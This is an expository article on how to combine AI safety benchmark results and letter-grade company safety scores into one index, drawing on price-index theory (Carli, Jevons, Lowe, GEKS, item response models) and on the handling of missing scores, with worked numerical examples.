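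In a report for ONS, Diewert (2013) recommended that the RPI drop the Carli index. The RPI lost its status as a National Statistic that year. ONS said the main reason was that the Carli formula was no longer international best practice. It had surveyed 30 countries and found none that used the formula. ONS began publishing RPIJ, an alternative version of the RPI that uses the Jevons index. *Is the Carli index flawed?* (Levell, 2014) assesses RPIJ.

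The RPI kept the old formula. Many contracts and government bonds are tied to it, so changing the formula would move money between borrowers and lenders. Phillips reported in *RPI to be reformed in 2030, but no compensation for gilt holders* that the Treasury refused to allow a change before 2030 to limit the effect on bondholders. A draft paper for a UK Statistics Authority (2025) advisory panel calls the argument over formulas "particularly toxic" and says it may return as 2030 approaches.

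*Consumer Price indices in the UK* (2016) defends the Carli index, arguing that prices bouncing up and down add much less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the RPI, and that the effect needn't be upward. This is compatible with a formula effect of 0.7 points, because the Carli index is higher than the Jevons whenever price ratios differ, even over a single step. By Diewert's approximation, a Carli index calculated backwards and then inverted would be lower than the Jevons by about as much. Because the Carli index fails the reversal test, there is no good reason to prefer the forward figure to the backward one, but this doesn't prove that the Jevons, which lies between them, gives the true rate of inflation. ONS accepts that no straightforward test identifies the best formula, and that one can construct cases in which any of them looks unreasonable.

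### Fleming and Wallace's proof

Computer engineers had the same problem when they reported each machine's speed relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued for averaging such ratios with the geometric mean. The run times below come from one of the paper's examples. The lower rows show the average ratios after dividing these times by each machine's times in turn.

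| | Machine X | Machine Y | Machine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Carli index, X as reference | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Carli index, Y as reference | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.125 |
| Carli index, Z as reference | 1.25 | 2.125 | 1.00 |
| Jevons index, any reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A lower index means a faster machine, so under the Carli index every machine ranks as the fastest when it is the reference. A manufacturer who could choose the reference could always make its own machine rank first.

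Fleming and Wallace proved that the geometric mean is the only average f with three properties:

- The average of equal numbers is that number: f(x, …, x) = x.
- The order of the tests doesn't matter.
- The average of products is the product of the averages: f(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ) × f(y₁, …, yₙ).

The last property, being multiplicative, ensures that the choice of reference model does not affect how two models compare. If xᵢ is the ratio of N's score to M's on test i, and yᵢ is the ratio of M's score to L's, then xᵢyᵢ is the ratio of N's score to L's. A multiplicative average gives the same result whether one compares N with L directly or through M.

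For two tests, the proof takes one line:

f(x, y)² = f(x, y) × f(y, x) = f(xy, yx) = xy

The first step holds because order doesn't matter, the second uses the multiplicative property, and the third holds because the average of two equal numbers is that number. Taking square roots gives f(x, y) = √(xy). With n tests, one multiplies the n cyclic shifts of the list position by position. Each position then holds the product of all n numbers, so f to the nth power equals that product. Unlike Luce's theorem about separate units, this proof doesn't need the average to be continuous.

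Machine-learning papers still rely on the result. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026) scores models by the geometric mean of their ratios to a reference model, and shows that dividing one model's score by another's cancels the reference.

A more intuitive argument for the geometric mean is that ratios combine by multiplication, but this holds for successive changes to one program, not for results on different tests. *Why ratios want geometric means* (wchargin, 2020) gives the example of doubling a program's speed twice, which makes it four times as fast. N's doubled failure rate in the first area and halved rate in the second affect different requests, so the resulting failures add up rather than multiply.

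The proof also has less bearing on ordinary leaderboards than people sometimes suppose. Leaderboard percentages usually aren't ratios to a reference model, and their arithmetic mean ranks the models without one. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) nevertheless cites Fleming and Wallace when it recalculates language-model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means.

### Why circularity leads to fixed weights

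Fleming and Wallace assumed that the tests are interchangeable. Without that assumption, circularity and independence of units still force the index to be a geometric mean, but the tests can have different weights.

Independence of units allows any unit for each test, so choose the units that make the reference's failure rates all equal to 1. Any other model's rates then become its ratios to the reference, which shows that the index can depend only on the ratios. Call it g(t₁, …, tₙ), where tᵢ = xᵢ/rᵢ. Circularity now says that g turns products of ratios into products of indices. As in the proof of Luce's theorem, a continuous function of this kind must be a product of powers:

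P(r, x) = (x₁/r₁)^c₁ × … × (xₙ/rₙ)^cₙ

Monotonicity makes every exponent positive, and proportionality makes the exponents add up to 1. Equal exponents give the Jevons index.

*The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) proves a more general version, which allows the index to depend on the quantities people buy as well as on prices. Diewert credits the formula to Konüs and Byushgens in 1926. *Fisher's Circular Test Reconsidered* (Funke, Hacker and Voeller, 1979) proves related results. Even in the general version, the exponents can't depend on quantities, so a good's weight stays the same however much of it people buy.

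Fisher had guessed that only constant weights satisfy circularity, and he took this as a reason to give up circularity. He thought that comparing prices in the United States and England requires different weights from comparing prices in the United States and France, because people in each country buy different things.

Two models' users may also send different mixes of prompts. Suppose M's users send 90% of their prompts to the first area, while N's users divide theirs equally. On M's mix, M fails 1.3% of the time and N fails 2%, so the ratio of N's failure rate to M's is 1.54. On N's mix, M fails 2.5% of the time and N fails 2%, so the ratio is 0.80. Economists call the first ratio a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index. Fisher recommended their geometric mean, which here is 1.11. Only Fisher's formula satisfies all twenty axioms that Diewert lists, but circularity isn't among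 them, because the weights change with every pair of models.

Fisher's objection is weaker for a safety leaderboard than for prices. A buyer wants to know how each model would perform with the buyer's own users, who are the same whichever model the buyer chooses. One set of weights is therefore right for all models, so requiring circularity has no drawback.

### Axioms that cannot hold together

Fisher's determinateness axiom requires that an index not become zero, infinite or undefined when a single price falls to zero. Safety tests often cause this problem by producing failure rates of zero. Qwen3.6 Max, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all have a published score of 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, which is a failure rate of zero to two decimal places. None of them could be the reference model for a Carli or Jevons index that includes this test, because calculating every other model's ratio would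 require dividing by zero.

Frisch (1930), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions Regarding the Form of an Index Number*, proved that no index can combine determinateness with independence of units and the base test, a close relative of circularity. Circularity and independence of units make the index a product of powers, as in the formula above, so a single zero factor makes the whole index zero, which violates determinateness.

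Frisch's proof assumed smooth formulas. Eichhorn's *Fisher's Tests Revisited* (1976) dropped that assumption and considerably weakened Fisher's axioms. The weakened axioms were still inconsistent as a set, although any proper subset was consistent. Eichhorn and Voeller's *Theory of the Price Index* covers the inconsistency and a general solution to it at book length. At least one axiom must be dropped, and Diewert's history recounts Frisch's complaint that economists couldn't agree on which.

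One option for safety tests is to keep the geometric mean and replace every zero with a small positive value, as *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) does when it rates how efficiently organisations use AI. The result then depends on the value chosen, as it did with Gemini's zero on BBQ.

The other axiom we could drop is independence of units, which Frisch would have given up sooner than determinateness. Dropping it leads towards the Dutot index, which allows zeros as long as the reference model fails on at least one test.

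There is a way to avoid the choice, if the publisher can supply weights from outside the data. The Lowe index, named after an English writer of the 1820s, compares the cost of a fixed basket of goods in two periods. For models, it is

(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)/(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)

where wᵢ is the amount of harm that one unit of failure on test i does. Like the $50 for an hour of attack time, these weights change along with the units, so the index stays the same. Diewert finds that the Lowe index passes every axiom that can be restated for a fixed basket, including circularity. It doesn't contradict Frisch's theorem, which covers only indices calculated from the two situations being compared.

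For M and N, the Lowe index depends on how harmful a failure in the first area is compared with one in the second. The index is 0.80 if they are equally harmful, 1.00 if a failure in the first area is twice as harmful, and 1.14 if it is three times as harmful. N is therefore safer than M if a failure in the first area is less than twice as harmful as one in the second. Knowing this threshold is more useful to a buyer than a Jevons index of 1.00.

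### Smith's objection

Smith accepted that the geometric mean gives consistent comparisons whichever machine is the reference, but called it "consistently wrong". To argue this, he used Fleming and Wallace's machines X, Y and Z, with weights of 0.6 for program 1 and 0.4 for program 2.

| | Machine X | Machine Y | Machine Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Relative to X | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
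| Weighted geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Relative to X | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

Y is the slowest machine on this workload, taking 36% longer than X, but the geometric mean ranks it fastest. Y halves X's time on program 1, which saves only 10 units of time, and doubles X's time on program 2, which adds 40, yet the halving outweighs the doubling in the geometric mean.

Smith proposes combining the raw results first and dividing by the reference afterwards. Dividing every total by the same number can't change their order or their ratios, so the choice of reference is harmless even without a geometric mean. AILuminate follows this procedure for its overall grade, pooling a system's responses before comparing the violation rate with the reference's.

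The two sides disagree less than Smith's phrase suggests. He notes that Fleming and Wallace also recommend adding up raw times, and that they used this same table to illustrate the rule. Their proof applies when only ratios are available, and it shows how to average them. Smith uses the table to show what can go wrong when one also has the raw times but discards them.

The objection also applies to M and N. On 1,000 prompts in each area, M fails 50 times in total and N fails 40. The Jevons index is 1.00 whichever model is the reference, but it does not reflect M's ten extra failures. The Dutot index of 0.80 is the ratio of N's total failures to M's.

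### With and without a shared unit

If a failure is equally bad on every test, the failure rates share a unit, and a publisher has no reason to rescale one test without the others. Independence of units then requires only that the index stay the same when every rate is multiplied by the same number. The Dutot index satisfies this weaker version of the axiom, so it satisfies all six axioms.

Many other formulas also pass all six axioms. If all failure rates are positive, dividing one model's power mean by the reference model's gives such an index for any finite exponent. For N relative to M, this index is 1.25 with the harmonic mean, 1.00 with the geometric mean, 0.80 with the arithmetic mean and 0.69 with an exponent of 2. So when the rates share a unit, the axioms rule out averaging ratios with the Carli index but don't settle which model is safer. The reason to choose the Dutot index is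 that it compares expected failures, though it needs weights if users don't send equal numbers of prompts to each area.

Quantities that share a unit can be added, but the total isn't always worth reporting. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measures how much energy models use on seven benchmarks. The total depends on how many questions each benchmark happens to have. The paper uses the geometric mean because changing the number of questions then multiplies every model's result by the same factor. In practice, the choice hardly affected the order of the models (the rank correlation was at least 0.985). Failure rates avoid this problem because they are already divided by the number of prompts.

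If the tests don't share a unit but someone can estimate the harm of each kind of failure, the Lowe index puts them on one scale. Without such estimates, for example when one test measures an attacker's costs in dollars and another measures how long an attack takes, only the geometric mean with fixed weights satisfies the axioms. It requires all results to be positive, and it measures the average proportional difference, not how much more harm one model does.

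The choice of weights remains a judgement. O'Donnell (2026), in *Proper Quantity Indexes for Coherent Productivity Comparisons*, similarly concludes that a small set of axioms is enough to make productivity comparisons consistent across time and place, but that many formulas and weights satisfy these axioms and none is uniquely correct. Diewert (2026), responding to O'Donnell's approach in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, notes a practical difficulty in that the axiomatic theory assumes a fixed set of periods, while new data keep arriving. Leaderboards also keep growing, which favours weights based on harm or users' traffic over weights derived from the listed models' results.

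## Comparing models that took different tests

In the HELM Safety table that the Future of Life Institute reprints, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro, with an average of 0.87 to DeepSeek's 0.80. But the averages cover different tests, because Gemini's leaves out its score of zero on BBQ, a test of social bias. On the four tests that count for both models, DeepSeek averages 0.885 and Gemini 0.873, a gap too large to be due to rounding. Including the zero would lower Gemini's overall average to 0.70.

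The zero is hard to believe, because each BBQ question has three options and guessing would earn about 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 in the Future of Life Institute's table from November 2025. HELM runs the test "0-shot", according to Stanford AIMS, so the model sees no sample answers showing the expected format. A failed run or a formatting fault is therefore much more likely than a model picking the wrong answer almost every time, though this is an inference, since the Institute doesn't explain the omission. Mistral Large 3's score of 0.14 is also far below chance, yet it counts in full. The averaging rule that Kaiyom and colleagues state for HELM makes no exception for suspect scores.

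Dropping a failed run is reasonable, but the average of the remaining scores isn't comparable with averages over five tests. Leaving a score out has the same effect as replacing it with the mean of the model's other scores. Gemini's published average is therefore the same as if it had scored 0.87 on BBQ, where the other seven models average 0.74.

### Matched tests

The simplest remedy is to compare models only on the tests that all of them have taken. This changes the order in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, where lower is safer. Qwen3.6 Max has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its published 56.3 is a mean of five tests instead of six. That puts it fifth of eight, ahead of Gemini on 57.7 and DeepSeek on 60.2. On the five tests that all eight models took, Gemini averages 55.6 and DeepSeek 54.1, so Qwen drops to seventh. The missing result helped Qwen because most models do badly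 on Agent Red Teaming, where the other seven average 71.7.

However, matching can discard relevant results. Grok 4.3 leads GPT-5.5 on those five tests (38.5 to 42.4), but GPT-5.5 leads on all six (42.3 to 47.1), and neither model has a missing result. Qwen's missing result is no reason to leave Agent Red Teaming out of a comparison between the other two models.

The set of matched tests also shrinks as a leaderboard grows. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined scores for 782 models on 64 capability benchmarks. Fewer than 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score, and no benchmark covered every model, so the 782 models could not all be compared on matched tests.

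### Filling the gap

Another option is imputation, which means filling the empty cell with an estimate. *Missing data in benchmark scores*, part of the documentation for the benchmark analysis package beam, describes two versions. One gives the model the worst possible score, on the view that a tool that fails to run is worse than one that runs and does poorly. The other gives it the average score of the models that have one. The documentation discourages the second version because it invents values and pulls the ranking towards the average.

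| Treatment of Gemini's BBQ result | Gemini | DeepSeek | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit it for Gemini only (as published) | 0.87 | 0.80 | Gemini |
| Omit BBQ for both models | 0.873 | 0.885 | DeepSeek |
| Count it as zero | 0.70 | 0.80 | DeepSeek |
| Use the other models' mean, 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Gemini |
| Use Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Gemini |

Gemini has the better five-test average if its true BBQ score is above about 0.54. That is likely because its predecessor scored 0.96, so the published order is probably right. But the evidence for that order is the predecessor's score, which the published calculation did not use.

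Giving a missing result the worst possible score is reasonable when the software being tested crashes. In a safety test, it is harsh if the evaluator's own scoring script caused the failure, because the score is then not evidence about the model.

### Chained comparisons

Two models with few tests in common can also be compared through a third. Suppose three models have these failure rates:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
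|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| Model E | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Model F | 2% | 2% | Not taken |

One way to compare two models is to take the geometric mean of the ratios of their failure rates on the tests they share. By this method, D and E are equal, since both have a geometric mean of 4% over three tests. D and F are also equal, at 2% over the first two. Comparing E and F through D therefore makes them equal, but a direct comparison on the first two tests shows E failing twice as often as F.

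The geometric mean satisfies circularity when the tests stay fixed, but here the tests change from one link to the next. Going from F to D to E and back to F multiplies the index by 1 × 1 × 0.5, so F appears to fail half as often as itself. Statisticians call this error chain drift. It can build up with each further link, which is a risk for any publisher that replaces some tests every year and links each edition to the one before.

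### A regression for incomplete tables

Statisticians who compare price levels between countries have the same difficulty, because shops in different countries stock different goods. In 1973 the economist Robert Summers proposed a solution that is now known as the country-product-dummy method. It fits one effect for each country and one for each product to all the prices that exist. With models in place of countries and tests in place of products, the regression is

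log yᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is model i's result on test j, aᵢ is the model effect, bⱼ is the test effect and eᵢⱼ is the error. The method finds the effects that minimize the sum of squared errors. The estimated ratio between models i and k is exp(aᵢ − aₖ), which equals the ratio of their geometric means if every model took every test.

The example above has round numbers in logarithms to base 2. D's results become 0, 2 and 4, E's become 2, 2 and 2, and F's become 1, 1 and an unknown m. The missing result can't contribute any error, so m has to equal the value that the model predicts for that cell, which is F's mean plus test 3's mean minus the overall mean:

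m = (2 + m)/3 + (6 + m)/3 − (14 + m)/9

The solution is m = 2.5, which corresponds to a failure rate of 5.7%. F's mean is then 1.5, and D and E each have a mean of 2. The regression estimate of F's failure rate is therefore 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, times that of D or E.

When only one model is missing scores, the regression compares that model with the average of the others on the tests it took. It compares the others with each other on all the tests, including those that matching would discard.

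The regression assumes that a harder test multiplies every model's failure rate by the same factor. This assumption doesn't hold for D and E, because D fails 16 times as often on test 3 as on test 1, while E fails equally often on both. The 5.7% estimate is therefore little more than a guess.

For HELM, the regression without logarithms gives Gemini an estimated BBQ score of 0.71 and an average of 0.84. With logarithms, the estimated BBQ score is 0.62. Gemini ranks above DeepSeek either way, which reverses the result on matched tests. DeepSeek's poor BBQ score lowers its average, whereas the regression assumes that Gemini would have done about as well on BBQ, relative to other models, as it did on the other tests. In the Risk Index, the regression without logarithms gives Qwen an estimated 79.6 on Agent Red Teaming and 60.2 overall, level with DeepSeek.

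### The GEKS method

A second method from price statistics, GEKS (named after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc), starts from the pairwise comparisons and makes them consistent. To compare two models, it links them through every model, including the two themselves, and takes the geometric mean of the resulting ratios. For E relative to F, linking through E or through F gives the direct ratio of 2, and linking through D gives 1, so the result is the cube root of 2 × 2 × 1, or 1.59.

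| Ratio of failure rates | Matched tests | GEKS | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| E to F | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| D to F | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| E to D | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Each method's ratios are consistent with one another, since 1.26 × 1.26 = 1.59. But GEKS rates E 26% worse than D, although both models took all three tests and came out equal. In its basic form, GEKS gives a comparison based on two tests as much weight as one based on three.

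Price statisticians like GEKS because it lets each pair of countries have its own weights, based on what people there buy. This advantage matters less for a safety leaderboard, because a buyer choosing between AI models has one set of users and needs one set of weights. The regression also works when some pairs of models share no test, as long as other models connect them. The extra step that GEKS needs would be hard to justify.

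Like the geometric mean, neither method can handle a failure rate of zero.

### Item response models

Educational testing offers a third approach, which also copes better with scores near 0 or 1. Item response models, the latent-trait models that Lin and Lin used, treat each question as an item with its own difficulty. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ gives a safe answer to an item is

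P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of a safe answer is one half, and the discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises around that point. If a is 1 for every item, the log-odds of a safe answer are θ − b. Like the regression above, this combines a model effect and a test effect, but it uses log-odds in place of logs.

Suppose one model gets 80% on an easy test whose items all have difficulty −1, and another gets 60% on a hard test whose items all have difficulty 1. With a = 1, the first model's ability is ln(0.8/0.2) − 1 = 0.39 and the second's is ln(0.6/0.4) + 1 = 1.41. The second model has the higher ability despite its lower score. The first model's expected score on the hard test is only 35%. The difficulties have to come from other models that took both tests.

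When every model has answered every question, item response theory changes the ranking little. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted six safety benchmarks separately, and the rank correlation between estimated ability and the plain safety score was at least 0.97 on each. The ability estimates do separate the top models more than the plain scores do. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models score above 0.95, and models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can be nearly five units apart in ability. Most of that distance comes from the log-odds scale, on which those two scores are 3.8 apart.

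An adaptive test deliberately gives models different questions, picking each one to suit the model's estimated ability so far. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that about ten such questions recovered the HarmBench ranking with a correlation of at least 0.92. Two models might share few of those questions, but their abilities are still measured on the same scale.

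### How Epoch AI links capability benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the benchmark's slope, and σ the same S-shaped function as above. They fitted this formula by least squares to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those models shared too few benchmarks with the others.

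Predictions stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by a positive constant and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. According to Epoch AI, the current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point and unit are arbitrary, the index is an interval scale at best, and "10% more capable" has no meaning. A model's value can also change when results for other models are added, because Epoch AI refits everything together.

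The formula assumes that one number describes a model's capability, which works best when the test-takers have similar strengths. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but find it useful. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. It underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and several Gemini models on one that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a separate rebuild, added groups of humans as test-takers. Its one-dimensional version had to exclude benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI.

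### Retired benchmarks in an AI price index

A linked scale can rank models reliably but still measure the gaps between them badly, as Zhu's price index shows. To find how fast AI prices fell at constant quality, Zhu needed a capability scale that would remain useful after most models got nearly everything right on individual benchmarks.

Zhu used ten benchmarks as anchors to link older and newer tests. Each had at least ten scores from before July 1, 2024 and ten from after, and could still distinguish between recent models. Zhu fitted the anchors first, then held their difficulties fixed while placing the other benchmarks on the scale. This stops a new benchmark with few results from distorting the scale, but any fault in an anchor affects everything linked through it.

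Six of the nine anchors that Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean their questions had leaked into training data. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models; the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices shrank from 59% to 32%. Under the method chosen in advance, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change within the margin of error.

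An index that chained each model's own price changes from month to month did worse, showing a fall of only 7% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, so a chain of matched models misses the improvement. A safety index that chained only the tests common to successive years would similarly miss any change that shows up only on new tests.

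### Is safety one dimension?

Safety benchmarks are much worse candidates for a single scale than capability benchmarks. Capability benchmarks are fairly good candidates because they tend to rank models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 according to Epoch AI.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 of their 192 models that had complete results. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they consider it firmly established only that at least two factors are needed.

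Models that do well on some of the benchmarks tend to do badly on others. Ability on HarmBench has a correlation of 0.89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, which also tests how models respond to harmful requests. Both have correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs is 0.10.

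This matters a great deal when results are missing, as HELM's table shows. If GLM 5.1's XSTest score is hidden and the regression is fitted without logarithms to the seven models with usable scores on all five tests, it predicts 0.98 for the hidden score, because GLM does well on the other tests. The actual score is 0.46. Using the prediction would raise GLM's average from 0.81 to 0.92 and put it ahead of Grok. GLM's XSTest result may be faulty, but the negative correlations in the larger study suggest that the prediction error is systematic. An additive regression predicts that strict models will also do well on over-refusal, so a strict model gets a higher average if it has no score on that test.

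Fonseca Rivera and colleagues go further and call the plain mean of all eight benchmarks incoherent. They show that 25 well-chosen questions recover its ranking with a correlation of only 0.79. For a mean of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with the last one reversed, the correlation is 0.96. But reversing OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would come first. That mean is easy to estimate because it measures strictness, but few buyers want the strictest possible model.

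The parts of an average don't need to correlate. A publisher with complete results and defensible weights can add up the expected harm from unrelated risks. The tests need to share a single dimension only when one has to stand in for another that a model didn't take. Spagliardi and colleagues take a similar view, calling validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed" because the benchmarks target different harms. A safer way to fill gaps is to estimate each factor separately, using only the tests that measure it.

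### Scores that developers don't publish

All these methods assume that a missing score is no worse than the model's other results would predict. That is doubtful when the developer decides which scores to publish. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found developers had used only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks to evaluate leading models by March 2024, which leaves developers a lot of room to choose.

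Suppose Mistral had withheld its two worst HELM results, 0.47 on HarmBench and 0.14 on BBQ. The mean of the other three is 0.92. The regression without logarithms, fitted to the same seven models, would lower this only to 0.89, well above the mean of 0.67 for all five tests, and Mistral would rise from last place to fourth. The regression adjusts for how hard the missing tests are for other models, but not for Mistral leaving them out because it did badly.

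Epoch AI warns that developers may pick flattering results, and it offsets this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this bias by estimating capabilities from recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported, and again from benchmarks that none had. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, about two and a half months of progress at the rate they estimate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This result is mildly reassuring about capability scores, but it provides little evidence about safety, and the comparison can't detect a developer that reports a popular benchmark for one model and omits it for the next.

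Independent testing is the best remedy. Where it isn't available, a publisher can count an unreported result as the worst possible one, which gives any developer with a better result a reason to publish it. This rule is fair only if the developer could have supplied the score. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, has no results on HELM or the Risk Index, and those gaps could be due to the evaluators' access or timing.

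A publisher who doesn't know why a result is missing can give a range for the combined score. Depending on its Agent Red Teaming result, Qwen's six-test Risk Index could be anything from 46.9 to 63.6, or third to seventh place. Gemini's HELM average could be from 0.70 to 0.90, or fourth to seventh place. These ranges are wide, but they need no assumption about the missing score, and Qwen's range still puts it behind GPT-5.5 and ahead of Mistral.

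### Batteries with no test in common

Sometimes two groups of models have taken entirely different batteries, for instance one built for coding agents and another for companion chatbots. If no model has taken tests from both, the data can't show which group is safer. In the regression, adding a constant c to every model effect in one group and subtracting it from every test effect there leaves all the predictions unchanged:

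(aᵢ + c) + (bⱼ − c) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The companion chatbots could be much safer and their tests much harder, or the reverse, and the fit would be equally good. Item response models have the same problem. Software may still print a common ranking, but that ranking depends on a built-in assumption, often that the two groups are equally safe on average.

One model that takes both batteries (a bridge model) is enough to determine c, but every comparison between the groups then depends on that model. Suppose it fails 4% of the time on the coding battery and 1% on the companion battery. A coding agent that fails 2% of the time on the coding battery has half the bridge model's failure rate, and a chatbot that fails 2% of the time on the companion battery has twice the bridge model's rate, so the chatbot seems to fail four times as often as the agent. But suppose the bridge model's rate on the companion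 battery is only 1% because its developer trained it on similar questions, and it would otherwise have been 4%. Without that training, the chatbot and the agent would have come out equal.

Using several bridge models from different developers would reduce this risk, and short adaptive tests could reduce the testing each one needs. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* links specialised scores in a comparable way, by reusing the general index's benchmark difficulties and slopes to calculate scores for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 160 then means that a model does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

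Such a link is informative only if the two domains are related. Other models could connect a developer that reports only TruthfulQA with one that reports only HarmBench, and the calculation would produce a ranking. But with a correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness, a model's result on one test would barely help predict its result on the other.

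## Combining letter grades and ranks

No set of prompts can test whether a company protects whistleblowers or has a plan for extreme risks. Experts can judge these things, but they usually give letter grades, which have an order but no agreed distance between them. A publisher who wants one figure per company must therefore choose a number for each letter.

### How the AI Safety Index gets from letters to 2.66

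The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to give nine companies letter grades in six domains. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise and decides how much each piece of evidence counts. The Institute converts the letters to US grade points, with 4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A, 3.7 for A- and so on down to 0.7 for D- and 0 for F. It averages the reviewers' points in each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight.

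The table shows the published letters and scores, along with the mean that the six letters would give by themselves.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Mean of the letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
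| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Every published score is higher than the mean of the letters. The Institute averages the grade points first and then converts the results into letters. It seems to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). An F in a domain can therefore stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7.

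This explains why Z.ai has a higher score than Alibaba Cloud, 0.88 to 0.87, even though Alibaba Cloud's letters are as good in five domains and better in governance. Z.ai's unrounded averages must have been higher in at least one domain where the two companies have the same letter. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's letter by a single step of 0.3, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the gap between these two scores.

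Rounding also affects whether OpenAI's grade appears to have fallen. The scorecard lists its score of 2.28 as a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the results chapter of the same document lists 2.28 as a C+. The boundary between the two grades is 2.3, so the apparent decline depends on 0.02 of a point.

### Which conclusions survive another coding

Grade points are one of many ways to number the letters. The position-by-position comparison used earlier on HELM's scores shows whether another numbering could change the ranking. OpenAI's letters, from best to worst, are B-, C+, C+, C, C and D+, and Google DeepMind's are B-, C+, C, C, C- and D. OpenAI is level or ahead in every position, so its mean is higher under any numbering that gives better letters higher numbers. The same is true of the higher-ranked company in every pair of neighbours in the published order except Z.ai and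 Alibaba Cloud, where the letters favour Alibaba.

Going by the published letters, no choice of domain weights could reverse the order of the top three either. Anthropic is level with or ahead of OpenAI in every domain, OpenAI is level with or ahead of Google DeepMind, and no other company beats Google DeepMind in any domain. With the unrounded averages, enough weight on risk assessment would put OpenAI first, because the Institute reports that OpenAI leads in that domain even though both it and Anthropic have a C+. The choice of weights can change fourth place even when only the letters are used. Alibaba has a C- for current harms and Meta has a D-, so if the printed letters are converted to grade points and the other five domains are weighted equally, Alibaba overtakes Meta when current harms get more than about 39% of the weight.

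These checks use the published letters, which already depend on how the reviewers' letters were coded as numbers. Suppose two reviewers give one company an A and an F, and another company a C and a C-. The grade-point averages are 2.00 and 1.85, so the first company gets the better domain letter. If a C were worth 2.5 and a C- worth 2.2, the second company would lead by 2.35 to 2.00. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the checks on the reviewers' own letters. The Institute could run them and publish the results without revealing anyone's grades.

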